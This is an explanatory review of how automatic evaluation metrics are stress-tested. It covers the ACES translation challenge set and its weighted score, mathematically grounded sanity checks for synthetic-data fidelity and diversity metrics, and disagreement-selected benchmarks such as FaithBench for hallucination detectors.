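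Other items can only be solved with the source. A German sentence says that the manager fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker. The English reference has only "the baker", the good translation has "the female baker" and the incorrect one has "the male baker". The makers also generated these items automatically, but worked backwards from English to the source sentence. They added "female" or "male" to English sentences, used Google Translate to turn them into German, French or Italian, and deleted any separate word for the person's sex from the result. They kept a sentence only if a program detected the intended gender in both versions.

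The researchers wrote some of the items on real-world knowledge by hand, in German and English. For a source meaning "A man was murdered", the good translation is "A man died" and the incorrect one is "A man was attacked". A murdered man must have died, but he may have been poisoned rather than attacked. Both translations are poor, and some readers would find "attacked" closer to the original. The label relies on a rule that losing information is better than inventing it, which also makes "pet" a better translation of "dog" than "labrador".

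Some automatic labels are doubtful. To make translations that are too general or too specific, a script replaced a noun in the reference with a broader or narrower term from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One example in the 2022 paper changes "John's son" to "John's male offspring", which is clumsy but means the same thing. The script always used the first meaning listed for a word, which the makers of ACES admit may not fit the sentence. Moghe and colleagues note that people checked every item in DEMETR, a comparable set of 31,000 items, which is an advantage over ACES. Without an estimate of how many labels are wrong, nobody knows what score a perfect metric would get in these categories.

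### Counting pairs and weighting categories

The score for a category resembles Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs ordered correctly − pairs ordered wrongly) / all pairs.

A tie counts as wrong. A metric that orders 750 of 1,000 pairs correctly gets τ = (750 − 250) / 1,000 = 0.5. The share of correct pairs is (1 + τ) / 2. Random guessing without ties gives a τ of about 0, and a metric that ties every pair gets −1.

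The ACES-Score combines ten categories:

ACES-Score = 5 × (addition + omission + mistranslation + overtranslation + undertranslation) + (untranslated + do not translate + real-world knowledge + wrong language) + 0.1 × punctuation,

where each name stands for that category's τ. Overtranslation means choosing too specific a word and undertranslation too general a one. The maximum is 29.1. The table shows some results from 2023.

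| Metric | Addition | Omission | Mistranslation | Undertranslation | Wrong language | ACES-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-BERTScore | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 18.0 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.60 | −0.31 | 17.9 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.61 | −0.42 | 17.3 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 13.3 |
| BERTScore | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.55 | 9.7 |
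| GEMBA-MQM | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.15 | 6.4 |
| chrF | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.16 | −0.59 | 0.69 | 3.7 |
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −0.86 | 0.66 | −2.8 |
| Random scores | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −3.6 |

The weights 5, 1 and 0.1 are MQM's penalties for major errors, minor errors and punctuation errors. Moghe and colleagues chose which categories counted as major. They treated untranslated text and the wrong language as minor because software or a human editor can easily spot them, and real-world knowledge as minor because they didn't want to penalise metrics for lacking it. These choices are judgements about severity and fairness and don't measure how often translation systems make each error. In the formula for overall error, a τ gives e_k, the failure rate on one kind of case, but the weights can't replace the frequencies p_k.

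Other reasonable weights can change the ranking. XCOMET-XL has a higher ACES-Score than BERTScore (13.3 to 9.7), but if all ten categories count equally, BERTScore has the higher average τ (0.46 to 0.39). Someone who publishes translations without an editor may well consider output in the wrong language a major error. Because the weights apply to whole categories, a missing "not" also counts no more than a missing adjective. Moghe and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the ACES-Score alone and worry that developers could game it by working only on the heavily weighted categories. They recommend it as a quick check on whether a change has improved or worsened a metric.

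### What the pairs revealed

No metric did best in every category. The failures also had patterns that correlations with human ratings had not made visible.

Many metrics reward overlap with the reference. BLEU's −0.86 on undertranslation means it ordered only 7% of the pairs correctly. In these pairs, the incorrect translation is the reference with one noun changed, while the good translation is a paraphrase, so the incorrect one usually shares more words with the reference. Neural metrics have the same weakness in a milder form. Most of them had little trouble with changed numbers in WMT's 2021 contest, but that test compared a translation with an edited copy of itself. ACES repeats the test for numbers and names at three levels of difficulty. In one example at the hardest level, the good translation is "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though", and the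 incorrect one copies the reference but replaces Madonna with "Garza". As the levels got harder, the average score of neural metrics that use a reference fell much more steeply than that of reference-free metrics.

Another set of items used sentences that keep most of the reference's words but change the meaning, for example by swapping the years in which somebody visited Oslo and Zurich. Metrics that use a reference averaged a τ of 0.05, which means they ranked about 52% of pairs correctly. Reference-free metrics averaged 0.24, or about 62%. An ordinary contest is unlikely to expose this weakness, because real translations that closely match the reference are usually good.

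Metrics given a reference also make little use of the source. UniTE, a trained metric, has one version that receives only the source and another that also receives the reference. On the items that require the source, such as the baker, the source-only version averaged 0.55 and the version with both averaged 0.03. Adding the reference lowered the score because the reference was ambiguous. Another set of items tested whether "since" meant "because" or "from the time that". MetricX-23 got all 106 items with the second meaning right and all 106 with the first meaning wrong, so it favored the same meaning regardless of the source. Several metrics showed a similar pattern with gender. The UniTE version with a reference scored −0.89 on women in jobs that don't fit the stereotype, and 0.93 on men in jobs that do.

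Some reference-free metrics nearly always scored a copy of the source sentence above the real translation. Many neural metrics, with or without a reference, also did badly when the incorrect translation was in a language similar to the right one, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. These metrics use multilingual language models that represent sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever the language. The test is somewhat unfair to a reference-free metric that cannot be told the target language. The Catalan sentence may well convey the source better, because it is a human translation and the Spanish one is a machine translation, but the score is still wrong for a user who wanted Spanish.

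### Were language models really that unreliable?

Moghe and colleagues also prompted three language models to rate each translation from 0 to 100. With a reference, the ACES-Scores were −0.02 for GEMBA-DA, which uses a GPT model, −13.2 for a small Flan-T5 model and −16.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Without a reference, GEMBA-DA's score fell to −12.0. The researchers concluded that language models were not yet effective at scoring individual translations.

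Ties probably account for much of this. If a metric gives both translations the same score in a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its τ is −t. LLaMA-2 with a reference scored between −0.55 and −0.65 in all ten categories, as it would if it tied 55% to 65% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The researchers recorded an output without a number as 0, so two such outputs tied. GEMBA-DA used only seven different scores for the whole set.

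The researchers' second measure, sensitivity, supports this explanation. It is the average difference between a metric's scores for the good and the incorrect translation, divided by the usual spread of that metric's scores. GEMBA-MQM, near the bottom of the table above, had the highest sensitivity for most kinds of error. For mistranslation it scored 1.57, against 0.72 for COMETKiwi. It seems to have missed many errors completely, giving both translations the same score, but to have heavily penalised those it found. Such ties are a weakness if the metric has to choose between two translations, but they differ from choosing the wrong one. The models are also old by now, and GPT-4.1 has since led WMT's system-level ranking.

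### Marking the wrong words

SPAN-ACES extends the set by marking the wrong words in every incorrect translation. Scripts marked 34,514 of the translations, and people marked the other 1,962. In a trial on 100 items, four annotators marked exactly the same words for 82% of the errors.

Metrics did far worse. COMET-22, which normally outputs only a score, had the best F1 score for finding exactly the marked words, at 26.9 out of 100. The researchers derived its error marks from how closely its internal representation of each word matched those of the words in the source and reference. When they used the source alone, the F1 score was 4, which again suggests that the metric makes little use of the source. XCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM, which are designed to mark errors, scored 10.6 and 8.7.

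These figures probably understate the metrics' ability, because the annotations cover only the error that each item tests, and a metric loses credit for marking any other error in the translation. However, the F1 score ignores false alarms in good translations. When Moghe and colleagues used the marks to rank the two translations in each pair, COMET-22 had an ACES-Score of −4.3, and GEMBA-MQM, with its marks weighted by severity, had 8.8.

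### Very poor translations and perfect ones

A tester can also test a metric by varying the overall quality of the translations. Most systems in WMT's contests are strong, but developers use the same metrics on half-trained systems and on languages with little training data. In *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023) tested metrics on worse output. They trained translation systems for four language pairs, saved copies at intervals during training, and used them to translate WMT's news texts. The earliest copies had BLEU scores below 1, and the latest had scores between 20 and 30.

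GEMBA-MQM gave nearly all of these translations its lowest possible score, so its scores did not separate hopeless systems from mediocre ones. XCOMET-Ensemble used a wider range of scores but distributed them similarly for every weak system. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors, ranked some of the systems in reverse order. Calibri-COMET22 gave two scores more than 200 times each on the English-to-German texts, mostly to the weak translations. This repetition was hard to see in its scores for the WMT systems alone.

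The gold labels here give only a rough order, because Lo and colleagues had no human ratings of the weak translations and relied on BLEU and spot checks. This order is enough to show that a metric is wrong if it ranks a nearly unreadable system above a much later copy, but not to determine how large the gap between two systems should be.

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics recognise translations with no errors. In the WMT data it used, annotators found no error in 19% to 63% of translations, depending on the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues compared individual translations of the same source, which gave them far more data than earlier comparisons of the top few systems. On English to German, COMET's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for all translations but 0.20 for those without a major error.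 For GEMBA-MQM, it fell from 0.46 to 0.37. Some decline is inevitable because good translations differ little in quality and many have the same human rating.

Their second test avoids this problem. They put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and checked whether error-free translations scored at least 0.99. Nine of the 15 metrics failed. The threshold favours metrics that count errors, since they give a perfect score whenever they find none. A metric trained to predict ratings may rarely reach 0.99 and still separate clean translations from flawed ones at a lower threshold, so it could fail this test only because of how its scores are scaled. GEMBA-MQM, which runs on GPT-4, had the best F1 score at identifying error-free translations, but it often gave perfect scores to GPT-4's translations when people had found errors in them.

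GEMBA-MQM was thus the best of these metrics at recognising clean translations but nearly useless for comparing bad ones. The right metric depends on the quality of the translations it will score, and a single correlation on contest systems does not show this.

### Do edited errors resemble real ones?

Some ACES items were made by inserting an error into a correct translation, but translation systems don't produce perfect sentences with one word swapped. Amrhein and colleagues accept that this method limits a test to translations with a single error, so they included many items in which the better translation also has errors. They also searched real machine translations for invented words, untranslated words and overly literal phrases, and corrected these to make the better version. For example, one system had translated a feathered dinosaur's claws as "crumbs".

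This only partly meets the objection. Only 427 items, about 1% of the set, contain real invented words. Many of the edited items have a more serious problem than being too simple, because their incorrect translation is a near-copy of the reference. Real systems never see the reference, so they will seldom produce such a translation. The failure rates on these items show that a metric depends on overlap with the reference, but they are poor estimates of how often this causes mistakes in use. The three levels of the number test also show how much the result depends on the translation around an error, even when the type of error is the same.

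Some of the failures are confirmed by real output. In WMT's 2025 contest, where some systems had used the wrong script for Serbian, COMET was poor at identifying very bad Serbian translations. But GEMBA-MQM did badly on ACES although it had come joint first when Perrella and colleagues compared real translations of the same source. The different treatment of ties and the wider range of languages in ACES may each explain part of that. A low ACES-Score is therefore not good evidence that a metric will rank ordinary translations badly.

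### Later challenge sets at WMT

WMT has continued to invite outside teams to submit challenge sets and analyse the results. The successors to MSLC23 added inputs that rarely appear in normal test sets. *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) tested metrics on empty strings and on text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages, and found inconsistent scores. Clearer instructions for using the metrics could prevent some of these inconsistencies, but others came from technical flaws.

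A year later, in *MSLC25*, the same team (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) still found serious failures on the lowest-quality translations. They used six Japanese-to-Chinese systems, the worst of which produced almost pure nonsense. COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had difficulty ranking the weakest systems, and UvA-MT scored the worst one about as high as the strong systems in the contest. UvA-MT's score is the average probability that a language model assigns to each word or word fragment of the translation. The worst system may have scored well because half-trained systems tend to repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict.

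The team also had the metrics score text presented as the translation of an empty source. The correct translation is also empty, but UvA-MT and another metric, Polycand-2, scored longer texts higher than shorter ones, and some whole passages scored near the middle of the range for real translations. Such a metric might fail to detect when a system adds material that isn't in the source. The researchers ask developers either to test their metrics on poor translations, which takes little effort, or to state that they have not done so.

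Lavie and colleagues list further weaknesses that the 2025 challenge sets exposed, including high scores for fluent text unrelated to the source and poor agreement with human judgments in low-resource languages. They also report systematic gender bias, which ACES had found three years earlier in the baker example.

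## Tests with a mathematically known answer: sanity checks for synthetic-data metrics

ACES relied on scripts, existing datasets and annotators to decide which translation was better, and some of its labels are doubtful. People testing synthetic-data metrics can instead calculate the right answer, because they can create both the data to be graded and the data it is compared with.

Synthetic data are records or images that a generative model produces to imitate a real dataset. A hospital might share synthetic patient records to protect privacy. Scorers in this field grade a whole collection of outputs by comparing it with a collection of real data. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes fidelity, how closely the generated samples resemble real ones, from diversity, how much of the variety in the real data they cover. A model that produces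 flawless pictures of a single breed of cat has high fidelity and low diversity. The usual score for images, the Fréchet Inception Distance, combines the two in one number, so a poor score doesn't show which one is lacking.

### From distances to a score

Most fidelity and diversity metrics turn each record or image into a list of numbers, treat that list as a point in a high-dimensional space, and measure distances between points. Improved Precision, a fidelity metric from 2019, draws a ball around each real point, with a radius equal to the distance to that point's k-th nearest real neighbour. The score is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one ball. Improved Recall, the corresponding diversity metric, draws the balls around the generated points and measures the share of real points inside them.

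Suppose the real data are the ages of five people, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 90, and k is 1. The balls around the first four ages reach one year in each direction. The 90-year-old's nearest neighbour is 67 years away, so that ball runs from 23 to 157. A model generates the ages 20.5, 21.5, 60 and 150. All four fall inside a ball, so Improved Precision is 4/4 = 1, a perfect score even though 150 is an impossible age. Without the 90-year-old, it would be 2/4. Improved Recall is also 1. The balls around 20.5 and 21.5 contain the real ages 20, 21 and 22. The ball around 60 contains 23 and 90, because the nearest generated age, 21.5, is 38.5 years away.

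Density, a fidelity metric from 2020, was meant to reduce the influence of such outliers. It counts how many balls contain each generated point, adds up the counts, and divides by k times the number of generated points. Here 20.5 and 21.5 each lie in two balls and the other two ages each lie in one, so Density is 6/4 = 1.5. Even without the 90-year-old, Density is 4/4 = 1, because the two good points are counted twice each, which offsets the two bad points that lie in no ball. Coverage, its companion metric, is the share of real points whose ball contains at least one generated point, here four out of five.

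### Six requirements and thirty verdicts

Researchers kept finding flaws like these and proposing new metrics to repair them, but each paper tested only a few flaws. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected the reported flaws and tested six pairs of metrics on all of them. They started from six requirements for a metric:

- Purpose: it measures something useful, which for these metrics means giving interpretable information about how generated data differ from real data.
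- Hyperparameters: it has few settings for the user to choose, and their effects are clear.
- Data: it needs no more real data than the user has. They set the limit at 1,000 points.
- Bounds: it has a clear lowest and highest value.
- Invariance: it ignores changes that don't affect quality, such as converting metres to feet.
- Computation: it runs in reasonable time.

All twelve metrics were fast enough, so the tests cover the first five requirements. The tests use 14 settings, ten from earlier papers and four new. Each setting compares an artificial "real" distribution with an artificial "generated" one. In the simplest, both are bell-shaped (Gaussian), and the generated one moves from one side of the real one to the other. Every metric should be near 0 at either end, where the two hardly overlap, and near 1 in the middle, where they are identical.

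A program averages ten runs and applies fixed rules to the resulting curve. To pass the bounds requirement in this setting, a metric must come within 0.05 of 0, 1 and 0 at those three points. To pass the purpose requirement, it needs only roughly the right shape, with the middle at least 0.2 above both ends. It must do this in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Most settings test both requirements, and each metric receives 30 verdicts, with 14 on purpose, 13 on bounds and one on each of the other three requirements.

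Some cases have two defensible answers. If the generated data spread much more widely than the real data, they cover all of the real data, but only thinly. Räisä and colleagues accept either a high or a low diversity score in this case, as long as the metric is consistent.

### Overlapping hypercubes

In one setting, the real points evenly fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the generated points evenly fill an identical cube shifted by h along every axis. In d dimensions, the overlap is a smaller cube with sides of 1 − h, so its volume is (1 − h)^d. Because the points are evenly spread, this volume is both the probability that a generated point falls where real data occur (fidelity) and the probability that a real point falls where generated data occur (diversity). The testers set the overlap at 0.2 by choosing h = 1 − 0.2^(1/d), so fidelity and diversity should both equal 0.2.

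| Dimensions | Shift along each axis (h) | Total distance shifted (h√d) | Typical distance between two real points (√(d/6)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 3.27 |

In one dimension, the shift is about twice the typical distance between points, but in 64 dimensions it is only 6% of the typical distance. A metric that relies on distances can therefore hardly detect the shift, even though four-fifths of the generated points still lie outside the real cube. None of the twelve metrics came close enough to 0.2 to pass. The program also checked whether each metric's scores changed by no more than 0.05 between 1,000 and 10,000 points. No metric passed this check when both datasets grew, but four of the six fidelity metrics passed when only the generated set grew.

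The arithmetic is certain, but whether it matters to a particular user is debatable. In 64 dimensions, no generated value falls outside the real range by more than 2.5% of that range. An error that small might be invisible in a photograph, so someone who wants realistic photographs could reasonably prefer a score well above 0.2.

### Nine of ten clusters vanish

Generative models often neglect part of the real data, a fault known as mode dropping. To simulate it, Räisä and colleagues made real data with ten clusters and removed nine of them from the generated data. They removed the clusters one at a time in one version and shrank all nine together until they were gone in the other.

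Every generated point still comes from a real cluster, so fidelity should stay at 1 throughout. The program requires its highest and lowest values to differ by no more than 0.05, and its first and last values to be within 0.05 of 1. Diversity should start at 1 and fall by at least 0.2 overall. It must also fall by at least 0.1 before the halfway point if the clusters disappear in turn, or before the 95% point if they shrink together.

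Coverage was the only diversity metric to pass on both purpose and bounds in both versions. Improved Recall had the right shape when clusters disappeared one at a time, but failed when they shrank together. This is probably because the few remaining points lie far apart, so the balls around them are large and can cover a whole cluster. Three fidelity metrics failed every check in both versions, although the generated data never contained an unrealistic point.

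These rules are lenient about how much a metric must change. A diversity metric that fell only from 1 to 0.8 when the data lost nine-tenths of its clusters would pass, so a pass shows that the metric reacts to the loss, not that its value is accurate.

### Results for each metric

The table adds up the published verdicts. The column "Other" combines the three requirements with one verdict each.

| Metric | Purpose (of 14) | Bounds (of 13) | Other (of 3) | Total (of 30) |
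|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fidelity** | | | | |
| Improved Precision | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Density | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| Integrated α-Precision | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Precision Cover | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Symmetric Precision | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Probabilistic Precision | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| **Diversity** | | | | |
| Improved Recall | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| Integrated β-Recall | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
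| Recall Cover | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| Symmetric Recall | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Probabilistic Recall | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Density had the most passes, but 12 of its 30 verdicts were still failures. The scores from all twelve metrics had the right shape in the sliding test, so the metrics can detect an obvious difference. None had the right shape when the real and generated data differed in one dimension and had the same distribution in up to 1,000 others. Suppose the real values in that dimension are centred on 0 and the generated values on 6. With 1,000 other dimensions, two real points are typically 44.7 apart, and a real point and a generated one are only slightly farther apart, at 45.1. A patient table with one badly wrong column could get a good score for the same reason.

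Metrics that repaired one flaw still had others. Unlike Improved Precision, Density has the right shape when there is an outlier, but it fails the purpose criterion when clusters shrink together, a test Improved Precision passes. Symmetric Precision was designed to detect when real and generated points lie on the surfaces of two nested spheres. It passes that check but fails the purpose criterion in four settings where Improved Precision passes. The check with a sphere inside a ring was introduced with Precision Cover, but in this version of it Precision Cover is the only fidelity metric with the wrong shape.

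Alaa and colleagues presented α-Precision as a fix for metrics that are sensitive to outliers and fail to recognise matching distributions. It handled the outlier, but in 64 dimensions its integrated version scored identical distributions at only about 0.5, which would indicate bad data in fewer dimensions. Van Breugel and van der Schaar co-wrote both papers, so this was partly a test of their own metric.

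### What a calculated answer makes possible

The correct answers come from mathematics, so the gold labels contain no annotator mistakes and the tester can draw as much fresh data as needed. Extreme cases whose correct score is 0 or 1 can also show that a metric's score is wrong, for example that a 0.5 should have been 1. A comparison with human ratings can't show this, though it can show which of two metrics agrees better with people. Each setting isolates one flaw, so a failure shows which flaw the metric has.

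The suite's selection of settings is somewhat circular. Many come from papers that had already reported failures by older metrics, so repeat failures by those metrics are unsurprising. The suite mostly adds information about how each metric handles flaws that other researchers had found.

### Do artificial failures matter on real data?

Räisä and colleagues argue that tests on Gaussians and cubes are relevant to real data because a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. They add that a real dataset will probably combine several of the flaws, and any one of them could spoil the score. By the same reasoning, a metric that passes every check separately might still fail when the flaws occur together.

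The outlier problem occurs in practice. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) evaluated 13 models that imitate CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ResFlow had the highest Density, 2.47, which the researchers traced to a few odd photographs. Four of them, including one of a toy ship on a stand, were outliers like the 90-year-old, and each had a ball that contained more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images. When the researchers capped each ball's radius at the median, ResFlow's Density fell to 0.00.

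Other failures carry over less reliably to real data. The same researchers repeated the shrinking-cluster test on CIFAR-10, using its ten classes as the clusters. The artificial version was designed to make four older fidelity metrics fail, and they did. On the photographs, only the Precision Cover and Symmetric Precision scores clearly fell.

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) drew two visibly different pentagons of points. Improved Precision, Improved Recall, Coverage and both symmetric metrics all gave a perfect 1.00. The team then added increasing noise to 5,000 photographs. Improved Precision and Improved Recall stayed at 1.00 even when the damage was plain to see, and Coverage fell only to 0.99. However, the real data included the undamaged original of every noisy image. An ordinary generated image has no such near-copy in the real data, so the metrics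 may detect damage better in normal use.

### When testers disagree about the right answer

A sanity check's verdict on a metric depends on whether the check's requirement is right. In one check, the real and generated data are Gaussians with the same centre but different widths. Räisä and colleagues require a high fidelity score when the generated distribution is narrower, because it lies within the real one. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, reject this requirement for 64 dimensions. Nearly all the real points there are about 8 units from the centre, while the narrowest generated distribution puts its points at about 2.5 units, where no real points occur. They therefore reversed the criterion, so that a metric now passes by giving a low score. The mathematics is the same in both versions, but the two groups disagree about whether fidelity means lying within the real distribution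 or resembling a real sample.

Researchers also disagree about how the size of the generated dataset should affect a metric. Räisä and colleagues think size should stop affecting the score after 1,000 points. Vashist and colleagues want a diversity metric to keep improving as the generated set grows, because each real image then has a closer match. In their test, they used real photographs as the "generated" images. Improved Recall stayed near 0.5 as the number of these images rose from 10,000 to 50,000, which they counted as a defect.

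Cut-offs cause smaller disputes. When Salvy and colleagues ran the original code, their metric Clipped Coverage scored two identical distributions at 0.947 in one setting and 0.941 in another. Both scores failed because the minimum was 0.95. Seven of the 360 verdicts on older metrics also differed from the published ones because the code drew different random numbers in each session. A single failure may therefore depend on the choice of cut-off or on chance. But as Räisä and colleagues point out in defence of their work, this can't explain the 12 to 21 failures of each older metric.

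### Passes, averages and newer metrics

The totals in the table are there for convenience and would be a poor way to rank the metrics. Six of the 30 verdicts come from three versions of the sliding test, so adding a fourth version would change the totals without adding much information. Räisä and colleagues give users a checklist instead. For example, someone whose data contain outliers should avoid Improved Precision, Symmetric Precision and Improved Recall, and someone who needs to know whether a model is good in absolute terms should trust none of the twelve metrics.

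An average error distinguishes a near miss from a gross error, which a pass or fail result does not. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes another diversity metric, moves points from six clusters into a seventh, so that the correct value falls steadily from 1 to 1/7. It then measures how far each metric is from the correct value. Averaged over this test, one with outliers, and versions of both on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.027 for the new metric, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.209 for Coverage. However, averaging can hide differences between kinds of data. Probabilistic Recall's average of 0.174 combines errors of about 0.08 on photographs with errors of about 0.27 on artificial clusters, and a user needs to know which applies to their data.

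No metric has yet passed the whole suite. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage limit how much any one point can add to the score. In the example with the ages, Clipped Density would be 0.5, the true share of plausible ages, before a final rescaling. With the original code, Clipped Density received a pass on 19 of 30 verdicts and Clipped Coverage on 14. Each passed only one more than the best older metric of its kind.

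In 2026 the same team identified a more general cause of failure, called hubness. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points become near neighbours of a great many others. The narrow Gaussian's points, for example, are about 8.4 units from a typical real point, while real points are typically 11.3 units from each other. The generated points therefore fall inside very many balls, and Density reached about 200. The team's correction, GICDM, rescales distances until every real point has about the same average distance to its neighbours, and rejects generated points that don't fit the pattern around them.

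On a revised suite, the correction raised Clipped Density from 18 passes to 23 and Clipped Coverage from 18 to 22. These totals aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, because the revised suite uses 10,000 points in most settings and has two rewritten criteria. At least one of Clipped Density's extra passes depends on the reversed rule for narrow Gaussians. But the correction also helped on real images. Guidance makes a model's images more typical and less varied, so it should lower measured diversity. For one image model, guidance raised Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 before the correction, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 afterward.

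GICDM helped several older metrics pass more of the suite's tests, but on photographs it often weakened their agreement with people's ability to tell generated images from real ones. Salvy and colleagues attribute this to those metrics' sensitivity to outliers in the real data.

Even the corrected metrics fail the hypercube checks and the check in which only one dimension is wrong. The researchers attribute these failures to straight-line distance, which treats all dimensions alike. The metrics also fail to distinguish whole numbers from decimals, so they miss the generated age of 20.5 in a class whose real ages are all whole numbers. None of them was designed to make this distinction, and users who need it can check for it with a line of code.

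## Cases on which scorers disagree: FaithBench and RubricEval

Unlike the shifted cubes, summaries have no formula that gives the right score, so an expert has to read each one beside its source. One way to save experts' time, which is expensive, is to run several scorers first and send the experts only the cases on which the scorers disagree. If one detector flags a summary and another passes it, at least one of them is wrong, and the expert's label shows which. However, the benchmark will omit any case on which all the scorers make the same mistake, because they agree on it.

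Suppose scorer A is wrong on 10% and scorer B on 20% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| | Independent errors | More shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 760 |
| Only A wrong | 80 | 40 |
| Only B wrong | 180 | 140 |
| Both wrong (never selected) | 20 | 60 |
| Disputed cases | 260 | 180 |
| A's accuracy on disputed cases | 69% | 78% |
| B's accuracy on disputed cases | 31% | 22% |

With independent errors, one scorer is wrong on each of the 260 disputed cases, whereas a random sample of 260 would include only about 73 cases where either scorer is wrong. But the two accuracies on the disputed cases always average 50%, however good the scorers are, so this is a mild form of circular selection. In the last column, A makes as many mistakes as before but looks better because B shares more of them, which keeps those cases out of the disputed set.

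Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. A search for disagreement would have missed the other 29. If the judges had erred independently, all nine would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one item.

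Better judges don't necessarily remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models' errors correlated much less with those of small open models (0.07) than with those of frontier models from other companies (0.42). Adding a weak judge would therefore bring some of the strong judges' shared errors into the set, along with many cases that only the weak judge gets wrong.

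Image-quality researchers have used disagreement between metrics for longer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a 2008 method that creates it. An algorithm alters a noisy copy of a picture so that its pixel-by-pixel distance from the original changes while the tested metric's score barely changes. If one of the resulting images looks clearly closer to the original than another with the same score, the metric has failed. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) instead starts with existing pictures, each compressed into 28 versions. It selects the pictures whose versions the metrics rank most differently, because human ratings should be most informative there.

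### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to hallucination detectors. A hallucination here is content in a summary that the source passage doesn't support, so even a true statement can count as one. For example, if the passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless contains a hallucination.

The summaries came from ten language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Vectara, a company where several of the researchers work, already had the summaries from its public leaderboard of hallucination rates. The five detectors compared for disagreement were Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo prompted as judges.

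FaithBench kept all ten summaries of a passage together, so that every model was judged on the same passages. It selected the 115 passages with the most disputed summaries, at least seven each. It then removed garbled passages and sports reports that the annotators couldn't follow, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries. Because up to three summaries of each passage could be undisputed, the benchmark may include a few errors that the scorers share.

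Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans of text. At least two people read each summary. They used three labels for the spans, and a summary without any marks was "consistent":

- Benign: the passage doesn't support the claim, but general knowledge or common sense does, and a reader would accept it.
- Questionable: people might disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
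- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that isn't benign, because it contradicts the passage or adds something unsupported and untrue.

Each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.749 when only consistent and unwanted were compared, 0.679 with benign added as a third class, and 0.582 with questionable added instead. The annotators first worked alone, with an alpha as low as 0, and then discussed their differences. The higher figures presumably describe agreement after discussion, so they overstate how much two experts working separately would agree.

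Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the rest as acceptable. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, for which guessing gives 50%. RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and here used GPT-4o to check them, scored highest at 62.3%. GPT-4o judging whole summaries reached 56.2%, HHEM-2.1-Open 52.0% and True-NLI 51.0%. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labelled consistent.

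### Did the selection cause the low scores?

Bao and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of the benchmark's rigour. But some of the drop was inevitable for the five detectors whose disagreements were used to choose the cases. When five detectors split three to two on a case, their average accuracy on it is either 60% or 40%, depending on which side is correct.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on FaithBench and three other annotated datasets, which lets us check how much this mattered. They warned that the detectors used to select FaithBench's examples might do worse on it than they otherwise would. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries, with the same prompt for all the general-purpose language models.

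| Detector | Helped choose the cases | Mean of three other datasets | FaithBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | yes | 70.1% | 52.6% | 17.5 |
| TrueTeacher | yes | 65.5% | 53.3% | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 82.4% | 62.5% | 19.9 |
| AlignScore-large | no | 61.0% | 50.3% | 10.7 |
| o3-mini | no | 80.5% | 63.3% | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 78.0% | 58.8% | 19.2 |
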